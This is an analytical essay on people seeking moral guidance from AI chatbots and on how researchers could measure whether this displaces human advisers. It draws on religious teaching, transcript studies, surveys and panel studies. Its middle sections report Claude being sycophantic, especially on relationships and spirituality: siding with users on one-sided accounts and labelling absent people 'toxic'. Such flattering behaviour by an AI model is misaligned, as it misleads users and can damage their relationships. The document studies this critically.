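Many religious texts treat counsel as part of a shared life as well as a way to get answers. In his letter to the Galatians, Paul tells Christians to bear one another's burdens. Many people turn to AI for emotional support because they don't want to burden anyone, so they are sparing others a duty that Paul thought Christians had to each other.

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is a formal letter of Church teaching on protecting the human person in the age of AI. *A Contract of Cooperation*, a discussion paper that Lang and Dahl drafted with Claude, quotes several passages relevant to moral advice. Leo writes that moral judgement cannot be reduced to calculation, because it involves "conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person". He says that AI systems have no moral conscience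 and do not bear responsibility for consequences. On this view, a chatbot that always gave the right answer would still not be doing what a confessor or a friend does.

Leo accepts that simulated advice and empathy can be "genuinely helpful". He worries most that people "may gradually lose the very desire to form genuine human connections", more than that they will mistake a chatbot for a person. This is a prediction, and someone could reduce their contact with other people without losing the desire for it. He also writes that people often flourish through limitations such as illness, old age and vulnerability. That suggests a reason to value the daughter's need for help, since it gives her family an occasion to care for her. Anthropic, unlike Leo, treats Claude's moral status as an open question, but even a chatbot with feelings could not visit her mother on Saturday.

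Jewish teaching also links guidance to company. In *Pirkei Avot*, a collection of rabbinic sayings, Joshua ben Perachiah advises people to find themselves a teacher and acquire a friend, and Hillel tells them not to separate themselves from the community. A chatbot might do some of the teacher's work, but it is harder to see how using one privately could satisfy Hillel's instruction.

Early Buddhist texts give friendship an even larger role while warning against simple deference. In the *Upaddha Sutta*, the monk Ananda suggests that good friendship is half of the holy life. The Buddha corrects him, saying it is the whole, because a person with good friends can be expected to follow the Buddhist path. In the *Kalama Sutta*, he tells villagers to consider whether acting on a teaching leads to harm and what wise people think of it, rather than accept it merely because it is traditional or comes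 from their teacher. The *Sigalovada Sutta* counts the flatterer, who approves of a person's bad deeds, among false friends. By that standard a sycophantic chatbot is a poor companion, although one that helped people examine a teaching might support the inquiry that the *Kalama Sutta* recommends.

These texts show what believers would regard as a loss, but they can't show that AI is causing it. Someone who consults a chatbot before going to the synagogue or the monastery may not suffer that loss at all.

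### When human advice is cruel, biased or unavailable

So far the comparison has been with a wise friend, but many people don't have one. The first guru the family in Chennai consulted only added to their grief. A gay teenager may have good reason to expect condemnation from his pastor. Other advisers mean well but can't be impartial, and some repeat what they are told.

Human advisers can also take over someone's moral decisions. Sliwa describes Maria, a timid woman with no self-confidence, who lets her husband make all of hers. Sliwa thinks Maria has gone beyond taking advice and seems to have given up her agency. A chatbot that helped her form her own views would do her more good than more instructions from her husband. If she started obeying the chatbot instead, she would be free of his control but still wouldn't be using her own judgement.

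People with nobody to ask lose none of these goods by using AI, unless it stops them from looking for someone. For others, the loss depends heavily on who the adviser is. The daughter would lose a lot if she stopped confiding in a generous sister, while Maria would lose little by confiding less in her husband. Counting displaced conversations would not show this difference, so researchers also need to know what those conversations provided.

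### The goods at stake and how to measure them

- **Moral understanding:** whether people can explain a decision without the chatbot's help and judge a similar case correctly by their own principles.
- **Moral skill:** how well they handle unfamiliar dilemmas after months of use, as rated by judges who don't know who used AI.
- **Feelings and motives that match the judgement:** whether they act on their conclusion, for example by still visiting a parent six months later.
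- **Accountability:** how often someone else later asks how the decision turned out, and whether the person reconsiders it as a result.
- **Knowledge of the asker's life:** how often an adviser raises a relevant fact that the asker had left out.
- **Shared consequences:** how many hours of help, or how much money, advisers offer after hearing about the problem.
- **A stronger bond:** how close both people say they feel, and how often each confides in the other.
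- **The adviser's own growth:** whether people explain and judge dilemmas less well once their friends stop consulting them.
- **The desire for human connection:** whom people choose to talk to when a chatbot and a willing friend are both available.
- **A community that knows its members:** how many households' troubles a priest, rabbi or elder has heard about in the past year, and how many of those households then received a visit or other help.

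## Counting who asks AI for moral guidance and whom they would otherwise ask

How much people are losing this way depends on how many moral questions they take to AI and how many of those they would otherwise have taken to another person. Researchers can estimate the first number from chat transcripts and surveys, although their results vary widely depending on what they count. The second number is harder to estimate because it concerns conversations that never took place.

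### Sorting a million conversations

AI companies hold the largest records of what people ask chatbots. To count a type of request, a company's researchers usually sample conversations at random and have an AI model sort them by a written definition. The researchers see totals and summaries instead of private chats, so the count depends heavily on how the definition is worded and how well the model applies it.

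Anthropic took this approach in its April 2026 study of personal guidance. It started with 1 million conversations from March and April and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. A model then picked out conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do, often in questions beginning "Should I" or "What do I do about", and excluded requests for facts or general opinions. The company sorted the remaining 37,657 conversations, or 5.9%, into nine domains. Health and wellness made up 27% of them, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. The other five domains were personal development, law, parenting, ethics and spirituality.

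This definition only partly overlaps with moral guidance. Someone choosing between two pension plans counts as seeking guidance even if the choice isn't a moral one. A widower who asks why his wife had to suffer may not count, because he isn't asking what to do.

Anthropic also measured how often Claude was sycophantic in these conversations. It used a model to check whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept to its view under pressure, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. By this measure, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In some relationship conversations, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Many people would otherwise take such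 subjects to a friend or a priest, so Claude may be least willing to disagree in the conversations most likely to replace a human adviser.

Anthropic's post gives no separate shares for ethics and spirituality, but its other figures limit how large they can be. The four biggest domains account for 76% of guidance conversations, so ethics and spirituality together make up at most 24%, or about 1.4% of all conversations in the sample. Spirituality has a tighter limit because relationships produced more sycophantic conversations than any other domain. Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations, and 25% of those were sycophantic, which comes to 3% of all guidance conversations. Since 38% of spirituality conversations were sycophantic, spirituality can have made up at most about 8% of guidance conversations (3 ÷ 0.38), or 0.5% of the whole sample.

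Both limits apply only to conversations whose main topic was ethics or spirituality. Many moral questions probably came up in conversations about other topics, such as health or relationships, so the share of conversations that include a moral question could be well above 1.4%.

The results changed how Anthropic trained its next models. Users had pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains, and Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when they did. Staff identified how users pushed back, such as by criticizing Claude's first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail, and invented relationship scenarios based on these patterns. Claude produced two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

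Anthropic tested the new models by giving them parts of real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and having them continue as if the earlier replies were their own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and less often on guidance overall. Many things change between models, so Anthropic could not say how much of the improvement came from the new scenarios. Because the test used only conversations that users had chosen to share and that already contained sycophantic replies, it doesn't show how often Opus 4.7 is sycophantic in ordinary use.

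### Handing over moral judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a more worrying kind of conversation, in which users delegate moral judgements to the AI. They call this "value judgment distortion potential", because it gives the AI's values an opportunity to override the user's own. They analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, and an AI model rated the relevant ones on four levels:

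- None: Claude helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives.
- Mild: users occasionally ask for Claude's opinion but keep the final say.
- Moderate: users regularly treat Claude as a judge of right and wrong, with requests such as "tell me if I'm a good person".
- Severe: users systematically hand over moral judgement, with statements such as "I only trust your ethical guidance".

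Severe cases were rare, occurring in between 1 in 10,000 and about 1 in 1,300 conversations. But a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the paper's illustrative figure, would still have between 10,000 and 76,000 severe cases daily.

Less extreme cases were much more common when people discussed their personal lives. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle reached the moderate or severe level for at least one of three problems: distorted beliefs, delegated moral judgements and delegated actions, compared with less than 1% of conversations on software development. In some of the personal conversations, Claude called people it knew only from the user's account "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship without first asking what the user valued.

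In a separate set of chats on which users had left feedback, users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to chats in general. Sharma and colleagues see this as a possible weakness of training AI on users' short-term preferences, though people may also have a strong desire to defer. The share of these conversations in the feedback data rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but the kinds of people leaving feedback may have changed.

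A low rating on this scale doesn't rule out displacement, and a high one isn't evidence of it, since a user might treat Claude as the final authority on right and wrong and still talk everything over with his brother each evening.

The ratings are also imprecise. Each one covers a single conversation, so they can miss a user who asks one small moral question every night. The model's ratings came within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so the ratings could still often mix up moderate and severe cases.

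Longer chat histories can show habits that aren't visible in single conversations. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, analysed 140,000 prompts from 52 people who donated their histories, along with 68,000 prompts from public datasets. They distinguished between asking AI for a judgement and asking for help reaching one. For example, a man who missed a funeral might ask whether he did wrong, or he might ask what to consider before deciding for himself. They made the same distinction for requests to interpret people, choose a course of action and write messages.

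Taking all four kinds of request together, Cheng and colleagues found that the use of AI to supply the judgement, decision or script itself grew between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users. To keep the count cautious, they left out people who only described a situation or said they felt sad, since the text alone could not show whether they wanted advice. Because only 52 people donated their histories, the data are better evidence that such habits exist than of how many people have them.

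Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes drawbacks in both main sources of transcripts. AI companies can analyze real use, but they often do so to answer their own questions. Outside researchers can study public datasets however they like, but these lean towards casual use. In an Anthropic pilot, three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude conversations. A similar project could count how often users mention someone they had thought of asking, or someone they were avoiding.

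### Asking people directly

Surveys count people instead of conversations, and they can cover human advisers users may never mention to a chatbot. Zheng et al. asked 348 US adults in March 2025 and another 347 that September, "How often do you seek moral advice from an AI chatbot?" Respondents answered on a seven-point scale from "never" to "once a day or more". They answered the same question about other sources of advice, including 13 unrelated to AI or religion, and reported how often they prayed and attended services.

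Respondents who were more religious asked AI for moral advice more often. The correlation between religious behaviour and asking AI was 0.31 in March and 0.33 in September, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In September, each additional point on the seven-point scale of religious behaviour was associated with an increase of about a third of a point on the scale for asking AI. The relationship held after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics. But religious behaviour accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked AI.

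Much of this link came from a general habit of seeking advice, as religious respondents also took moral questions to the 13 other sources more often. Considered alone, that habit accounted for 81% of the link in March and 66% in September. A smaller part came from a belief that chatbots are trusted authorities on moral questions.

Zheng et al. conclude that AI complements human and religious advisers rather than displacing them. As further support, they found that among more religious respondents, those with better access to other sources of moral advice asked AI more often. That result did not hold when they measured religiosity by asking "To what extent do you consider yourself to be religious?"

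Their conclusion goes further than a one-time survey can support. Suppose Anna used to ask other people ten moral questions a month, and Ben asked two. Once a chatbot is available, Anna asks it three of her questions and people the other seven, while Ben still asks people both of his. A survey would then show that whoever asks people more also asks AI more, which looks like supplementation. Yet each question Anna asked AI replaced a conversation with someone. The survey could reveal this only if it also recorded how many questions she used to ask people, or how many she would ask them now without AI.

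Survey answers also depend on people noticing and admitting what they do. Cheng and colleagues found that people underestimated how often they handed personal judgements to AI, and many were surprised and unhappy when they saw an analysis of their chats. Zheng et al. add that religious respondents may underreport the habit if they think their faith disapproves of it.

A more concrete question may catch more of these users. Elon University's survey covered advice on difficult situations with other people, and its figures imply that roughly 13% of US adults use AI for this. Many such situations involve a moral question, but some are only awkward, like a colleague who talks too much. Pollsters could reduce the problem by describing several specific situations, such as deciding whether to forgive someone, and asking whether respondents had discussed anything similar with AI in the past month.

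### Why the counts differ so much

Published figures on personal uses of AI range from about 2% to more than 10%. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. In 2025, Anthropic classed 2.9% of Claude conversations as "affective", meaning users came with emotional or psychological needs. The figure for personal guidance in its 2026 study was 5.9%, and Elon University's figure was 13%.

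Part of the gap comes from definitions. The ChatGPT analysis had a separate category for practical guidance, which was much larger at 28.8% and may include some requests that Anthropic would count as personal guidance. Anthropic's 2025 category covered companionship and romantic roleplay as well as advice about other people, but it included a question about a career move only if an emotional need prompted it. The rise from 2.9% to 5.9% is therefore not evidence that personal use of Claude doubled in a year.

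The figures also measure different things, so the same behavior can produce different percentages. In a hypothetical month, 1,000 people each have 20 conversations with a chatbot, and 300 of them seek moral guidance in two conversations each. Those 600 conversations are 3% of the 20,000 total, but the people who had them are 30% of users. If users average 4 messages in a guidance conversation and 10 in any other, guidance accounts for 2,400 of 196,400 messages, or 1.2%. A survey that asked whether people had *ever* sought moral guidance from AI would give a figure above 30%, because some users ask in one month and others in the next.

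Converting a share of conversations into a share of people takes two more numbers:

share of people who ask = share of conversations × conversations per person ÷ guidance conversations per person who asks

In the example, this gives 3% × 20 ÷ 2 = 30%. The last number is hard to get in practice because company samples rarely follow the same person across conversations. Anthropic's 2026 study kept one conversation per user, and its 2025 sample had at most 1.15 per user, according to an Anthropic appendix.

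That gap in the data leaves the share of users who seek guidance very uncertain. Suppose each Claude user also has 20 conversations a month, and 5.9% of all these conversations are for personal guidance, an average of 1.18 per user. If every conversation were equally likely to be for guidance, whoever the user was, about 70% of users would ask for it at least once a month. They would occasionally ask AI something they might have asked a friend. If those who asked did so six times each, only about 20% of users would ask, but their habit could replace many of their conversations with other people, while most users' friendships would be unaffected.

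### Where the questions would have gone

Anthropic found that 22% of people seeking guidance from Claude mentioned having also looked for support elsewhere. Some of the other 78% may have done so too, since people have no particular reason to tell a chatbot about a talk with their mother. The 22% also includes people who mentioned only digital sources, so we can't tell from it how many had spoken to someone. Even a user who has already confided in one friend may be asking Claude instead of a second friend.

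Competition economists also estimate where people would go if one option disappeared, for example when two companies want to merge. They use a measure called the diversion ratio. Suppose a bakery stops selling rye bread and loses 200 sales a week, while the shop across the street sells 50 more loaves a week. The diversion ratio from the bakery to that shop is 50 ÷ 200, or 25%. Customers buy something else in place of the other 150 loaves, buy them elsewhere, or do without. If AI became unavailable and 25 of every 100 questions went to people instead, the diversion ratio from AI to people would be 25%, which is a displacement rate of 25.

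People can ask a chatbot a question and then ask a friend the same one. Talking to a chatbot can also leave them ready to talk to someone they would never have approached otherwise. The table follows 100 invented questions that people put to AI in one month.

| Where the question would have gone without AI | Questions | Questions also discussed with a person after the AI chat | Change in conversations between people |
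|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 25 | 7 | −18 |
| A search engine | 35 | 2 | +2 |
| No one | 40 | 4 | +4 |
| Total | 100 | 13 | −12 |

The displacement rate is 25, because 25 of the 100 questions would otherwise have gone to a person. In seven of those cases the user talked to someone anyway, as when the daughter asks a chatbot at midnight and rings her sister in the morning, so 18 conversations were lost. Six of the other 75 questions led to conversations that would not have happened without AI, perhaps because the chatbot helped someone plan what to say. People therefore had 12 fewer conversations, about half the number implied by the displacement rate alone. If 20 of those 75 questions had led to new conversations, people would have had two more conversations than without AI, and the displacement rate would still be 25.

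The totals don't show who lost a conversation and who gained one, or how much each conversation mattered. For example, all 18 lost conversations might have been with sisters and old friends, and the six new ones with counsellors.

Any estimate of the displacement rate also depends on how researchers imagine AI becoming unavailable. If a chatbot company charged a small fee per question, the first users to stop would probably be those with a willing friend nearby, and they would take many of their questions to people. Users with nobody else to ask would be more likely to pay. If the chatbot disappeared altogether, these lonelier users would lose it too, so a smaller share of the lost questions would go to a person. The displacement rate describes this second case.

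The displacement rate can fall because displacement has already happened. In the first year, the daughter would have asked her sister if she had not had a chatbot. By the fifth year the sisters may hardly speak, and without the chatbot she would ask no one. A researcher who first measured the rate then would find it low and might conclude that AI was only helping people who had no one to ask, although it had helped to put them in that position. Early estimates, or comparisons of new users with long-standing ones, would make this easier to detect.

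### Three ways to estimate the displacement rate

The cheapest method is to ask users. Just after someone discusses a moral question with a chatbot, researchers could use a short survey to ask what they would have done if the chatbot had been unavailable. The choices could include asking a particular person, searching online, waiting, or letting the matter drop.

People may not know whom they would have asked, however. Once the chatbot has helped, the problem can seem too small for a phone call, which would make the estimated rate too low. Others may like to think they would have called their mother, which would make it too high. The survey also needs to specify a period, such as the following week, because the daughter would have asked no one at midnight but might have asked her sister by noon the next day.

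One published result comes close to this approach. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) surveyed about 2,000 Claude users, and 7% turned to AI instead of asking for help, according to Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the findings. This isn't a displacement rate, which is a share of questions, because it counts someone who did so once the same as someone who does so daily. The figure also isn't specific to moral questions, so it may include people who stopped asking colleagues for help with spreadsheets. Anthropic has proposed interviewing people after they receive guidance from Claude, which could provide the missing detail if the interviews covered each question separately.

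Diary studies depend less on imagination. For a few weeks, participants write down every moral question that troubles them and whom or what they ask about it. Researchers can see which questions participants take only to AI, which they take to both AI and people, and which they keep to themselves, as well as whether they consult AI before or after talking with a friend. But keeping a diary may change the participants' habits. For example, someone who writes "asked no one" three days in a row may decide to call his brother.

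A diary can also make AI look better for relationships than it is, because people in a crisis seek more advice from everyone. In an ordinary week, a woman might ask AI one moral question and her friends two. Then her marriage runs into trouble, and she asks AI six and her friends four. Her diary shows that she talked to friends more in the week she used AI more. But if she would have asked her friends seven questions without AI, it displaced three of those conversations. To separate the effect of AI from that of the crisis, researchers would need her AI use to change for a reason unrelated to the crisis, such as an unexpected outage.

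In a choice experiment, researchers describe a situation and ask participants whom they would consult, varying the options at random. A sister might be awake or asleep, a priest might be available today or next week, and a chatbot might be free of charge, expensive or missing from the list. By comparing the answers, the researchers can work out whom participants would ask if the chatbot were not an option. But participants may choose "my priest" on a screen even if they would find it very hard to tell him about an affair. The list may also remind them of people they would not have thought of asking. Both problems would tend to inflate the estimated displacement rate.

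The way researchers calculate the displacement rate can also introduce error. Suppose that out of 100 questions, participants take 50 to AI, 30 to a sister and 20 to a search engine. Under a simple statistical model, if AI disappeared, its 50 questions would divide between the other two in the same proportion as before, with 30 going to the sister and 20 to the search engine. The displacement rate would then be 60 percent. But people who chose AI for its privacy would mostly prefer the search engine. If only 10 of the 50 questions went to the sister, the true rate would be 20 percent. Researchers can avoid this mistake by asking participants for their second choice, or by using a model that allows people with similar reasons to switch in similar ways.

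Some of these errors raise the estimate and others lower it, so a result that held across several methods would be more convincing than a result from one. Researchers could question users right after a chat, check a week later whether they had talked to anyone, and compare the answers with what people do when they give up AI for a time. They would also need to repeat the work as chatbots change. In data from 1,015 people, Cheng and colleagues found that users handed over more of their judgement to models that favoured a particular point of view, so an estimate for one chatbot may not apply to the next.

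## Following the same people over months and years

Researchers can use a panel study to track how people's relationships change as their use of AI rises or falls, rather than asking them whom they would have consulted without AI.

### Why one survey cannot show which came first

One-time surveys have given conflicting results on whether people who use AI for company are better or worse off. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* covers older people in Guangzhou, China. Those who used AI for company were less lonely, and the difference was larger among people with weaker human ties. In a *Nature Human Behaviour* study that Stanford (2026) summarised, Yutong Zhang, Diyi Yang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. People who used it mainly for companionship had lower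 well-being than other users (a coefficient of −0.48), although more intensive use in general went with higher well-being (0.27).

Causation could run in either direction for both results. AI may keep the Guangzhou users company, or sociable people may be quicker to try it. Character.AI may lower its users' well-being, or people with lower well-being may be more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, as Yang's team acknowledged in their paper. Yang told Stanford that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI", but the survey can't establish that AI is the cause.

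Suppose a July survey measures loneliness on a scale from 20 to 80, and heavy chatbot users average 46 while everyone else averages 40. If the heavy users already averaged 46 in March, before they started using chatbots heavily, they were lonelier to begin with. If both groups averaged 40 in March, the heavy users became lonelier after they started. The July survey alone cannot show which of these happened.

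### How a lagged model separates the two directions

A panel study supplies the missing March figures. Researchers often analyse them with a cross-lagged panel model, which in its simplest form is a pair of equations. Both measures are in standard deviations from the average:

loneliness in July = a × loneliness in March + b × AI use in March + remainder

AI use in July = c × AI use in March + d × loneliness in March + remainder

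The remainder is whatever the March answers fail to predict. The coefficients mean the following:

- *a* shows how far differences in loneliness last from March to July.
- *b* shows whether heavier AI users in March are lonelier in July than people who were equally lonely in March but used AI less.
- *c* shows how far differences in AI use last.
- *d* shows whether lonelier people in March use AI more in July than people who used it equally in March but were less lonely.

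Suppose two women were both one standard deviation lonelier than average in March. The first used AI an average amount, and the second used it one standard deviation more. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.1, the model predicts that in July the first will be 0.6 standard deviations lonelier than average and the second 0.7. If AI had no effect on loneliness and lonely people started using chatbots more, *b* would be close to zero and *d* would be positive.

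This simple model can go wrong when people differ in lasting ways. A shy man may usually be lonely and use AI heavily. If he has a good week in March, his answer that month understates his usual loneliness. His heavy AI use still reflects that loneliness and so helps predict his later answers, which can make *b* positive even though AI had no effect on him. A newer version, the random-intercept model, estimates each person's usual levels of loneliness and AI use. It then tests whether people become lonelier than usual after using AI more than usual.

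The newer model needs at least three rounds of questions, known as waves, and even then it may not produce a stable estimate. It didn't in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a short three-wave study. In the simpler model, students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second wave were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about social interaction, which in turn predicted more loneliness. Without the newer model, it is hard to tell whether chatbots made students more anxious or anxious students had valued chatbots all along.

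### A year of chatbot use and loneliness

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) came closer to studying moral guidance than most panel studies do. The sample included 2,149 adults with an average age of 40, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Half lived in the United Kingdom, 28% in the United States, 14% in Canada and 8% in Australia. The study ran four waves over 12 months. Of the participants, 979 completed all four waves and 466 completed three, so about a third answered only once or twice.

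Participants reported how often in the past four months they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as asking for advice on life decisions, having regular social conversations and seeking companionship. In each wave, between 26% and 30% had used chatbots in these ways, and the average frequency didn't change significantly over the year.

Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways. The first was a single question about how emotionally isolated participants felt from other people. Participants who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and those who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. The second was a broader measure of how socially connected participants felt. Feeling less connected also predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

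In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributed the difference to the broader measure being part of a stable self-image, which a technology is unlikely to reshape in a few months, while feelings of isolation shift more easily. That is plausible, but the isolation result could also be partly chance, because it rests on one question. Folk and Dunn called their analyses exploratory and cautioned against strong conclusions.

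Any effect is probably modest. In 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, Folk said the effects were small and about the same size in both directions. He thought the pattern would fit people talking to AI instead of to someone more rewarding, but he advised against calling it a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could increase both chatbot use and loneliness. The study checked for some such changes, including moving home, breaking up and becoming a parent. Participants felt less connected after a breakup but didn't use chatbots more, so breakups are unlikely to explain the link.

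Both measures describe feelings, so neither shows whether participants had fewer conversations with other people. The measure of chatbot use is also broad. The daughter would count as a social user if she asked a chatbot whether to move her mother into a care home, and so would a man who spends every evening with a virtual girlfriend. If only people like him became more isolated, the combined figure would still rise.

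### Companion users and time spent with other people

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed up their Character.AI research with *Living with AI Companions*, a panel study that did ask about human contact. They surveyed 1,182 US users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. They measured how much of users' daily lives the chatbots took up, how far users turned to chatbots for companionship, and how willing users were to share personal matters with them. They measured well-being by averaging the answers to six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support.

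People who used chatbots more intensively at the start also tended to do so a year later (a coefficient of 0.43). By then they also tended to use chatbots more for companionship (0.32) and to be more willing to confide in them (0.28), even after the researchers controlled for their earlier habits. This pattern is consistent with path dependence.

The evidence that this use lowered well-being is weaker. Zhang and colleagues found no significant direct link between intensity of use at the first survey and well-being a year later, after controlling for earlier well-being and use at the second survey (−0.03). Intensity at the second survey had a small negative link with well-being at that time (−0.08). When the researchers estimated people's use between the two surveys, the link with later well-being weakened as they gave the first survey more weight. This could mean that chatbots affect well-being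 quickly, or that people who are currently unhappy use them more.

They then tested for displacement. People who used chatbots more intensively at follow-up spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14). Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of about −0.02. On a well-being scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, a person whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average would score about 0.2 points lower through this indirect link. The results for companionship and confiding were similar.

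Zhang and colleagues interpret this as support for displacement, but they asked about in-person time only at follow-up. The link between chatbot use and human contact therefore comes from a single survey, even though they ran a panel study. A woman who had recently moved to a new city might talk to chatbots more because she saw fewer people. Asking about in-person time in the first survey would have shown whether heavy users' contact fell or was already low.

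The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and less intensive chatbot use than those who dropped out. The researchers adjusted for these differences but couldn't adjust for unmeasured ones. When the 331 participants still using chatbots described the relationship, only about 7% of their descriptions were of an adviser for reflection and support. Even in that group, many may have wanted comfort more than moral guidance.

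### Two years of posts from Replika users

A team led by Aalto University in Finland studied a longer period using public Reddit posts rather than surveys. For *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for people who wrote "my Replika" or "my Rep" and collected everything they had posted in the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum. The analysis covered nearly 2,000 users, according to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*.

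Yuan and colleagues compared Replika users with three other groups: people who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about neither. They matched users who had been similar beforehand, then compared how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose 4% of posts by Replika users and by one comparison group mention loneliness at first, and a year later the figures are 7% and 5%. The share rose by 3 percentage points for Replika users and 1 for the comparison group, so the estimated effect of Replika is the difference, 2 points.

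The results were mixed. Replika users began to write more about grief and relationships, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of the comparison groups. In interviews with 18 users of AI companions, some said they had used the chatbot to practise difficult conversations, including one they needed to have with a supervisor at work, while others described relying on it too much or withdrawing from people.

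Difference-in-differences works only if the groups would have changed in the same way without Replika. That is doubtful here, because interviewees often said they had turned to an AI companion during a period of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown. Someone whose marriage is failing may join a Replika forum and then write more about loneliness because of the marriage. Matching on earlier posts can't correct for trouble that had not yet begun or that the person had not written about. The forum may also encourage people to discuss loneliness. More posts about relationships could mean that users saw people more or that they missed them.

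### What panel studies cannot rule out

Researchers can ask about breakups and house moves, but a friendship that slowly weakens may not be on their list of life events. The daughter might start asking a chatbot for advice because her sister has become short with her. She would then report using AI before she reported losing a confidant, even though that loss began first.

The interval between waves also matters. If a chatbot comforts someone on Monday and the effect wears off by Friday, a survey every four months will miss it. A year may be too short to detect the loss of skills that people practise only a few times a year, such as telling a friend that he has behaved badly.

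People's social habits were also changing before chatbots became popular. The Association for Psychological Science describes psychologist Valeria Pfeifer's analysis of audio recordings from more than 2,000 people. Between 2005 and 2019, the average number of words people spoke each day fell by 338 every year. A decline that affected everyone equally would not distort a comparison between AI users and other people. But if people who prefer typing to talking were already losing conversations faster and also took up chatbots sooner, researchers running a panel study could wrongly attribute the difference to AI.

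Most of these studies concern companion chatbots, which can take up whole evenings that someone might have spent with friends. Asking a chatbot a moral question may take ten minutes, too little to show up in a survey about hours spent with other people, but it could still replace the only serious conversation someone would have had with her sister that month. A panel study of moral guidance would therefore need to ask how many confidants people have and what they last discussed with them.

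### When reliance becomes dependence

Researchers also need to distinguish frequent use from harmful use, and some questionnaires mix the two. Zhang and colleagues used a scale of chatbot intensity that includes questions about both minutes of use per day and whether people feel out of touch after a while without their chatbots. A heavy user who would hardly miss the chatbot could get the same score as a light user who would miss it badly.

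Whether a study measures use or dependence can change its conclusion. In the Guangzhou survey, people who used AI for company were less lonely, but among those users, the more emotionally dependent were lonelier. LLM-D12, a questionnaire about dependence on language models, separates dependence on AI for tasks from emotional dependence on it as a companion. Dependence on AI for moral guidance doesn't fit neatly into either category. A man who can't forgive his brother until a chatbot approves may feel no attachment to the chatbot, and a question about getting work done wouldn't detect his problem.

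In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish emotional reliance from overreliance by its kind rather than by setting a limit on the amount. They explain that in research on AI-assisted decisions, reliance becomes overreliance when someone accepts a wrong answer, but emotional support has no equivalent test. They therefore define emotional overreliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. Someone who tells a chatbot about their day every evening would not meet this definition on that basis alone, but might if they cancelled dinners with friends to do so.

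The researchers turned this definition into 14 behaviours to look for in conversations, and listed 35 kinds of harm separately. They examined 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, leaving out those that were purely role-play. They found at least one of the behaviours in 63.2% of the conversations, but harm connected with the AI in 10.5%.

The 63.2% figure is not a rate of dependence, because 62% of the behaviours recorded were either sharing details of one's private life or treating the AI as a genuine companion, and a person could do either without feeling any compulsion. The behaviours were also concentrated in a few relationships, with five conversations containing 61% of the messages that showed any of them.

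One of the 14 behaviours, which the researchers call emotional deference, is close to moral guidance. Users give the AI authority over emotionally important judgements, such as whether their reaction to someone was justified. This appeared in 13 conversations, while signs that a user felt no need to talk to other people appeared in five. Displacement may have been more common than that suggests, since the daughter is unlikely to tell a chatbot that she has stopped ringing her sister. Automatic monitoring may not help much. The AI models that Nguyen and colleagues tested as detectors performed satisfactorily on 12 of the 14 behaviours but missed every case of users feeling no need for others. With only five examples, it is hard to know whether better detectors would also miss them.

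### How an early finding about the internet faded

Robert Kraut, who co-wrote the Character.AI panel study, investigated a similar worry about the internet in the 1990s. In *Internet Paradox* (1998), he and his colleagues followed 169 people in 73 Pittsburgh households during their first year or two online. The more people used the internet, the less they talked with family members at home, the more their social circles shrank, and the lonelier and more depressed they became. The researchers called this a paradox because people used the internet heavily to communicate.

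In *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002), Kraut and his colleagues reported on 208 people from the same project after three years and found that the negative effects had largely disappeared. They also followed 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television. In this second group, greater internet use was generally associated with more communication, social involvement and well-being.

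One possible reason is that more people had friends and relatives online by the late 1990s, so an hour online was more likely to include contact with someone they knew. The first users may also have learned to use the internet better, or the original result may have been partly due to chance. A panel study that stopped in 1998 could not have distinguished between these explanations.

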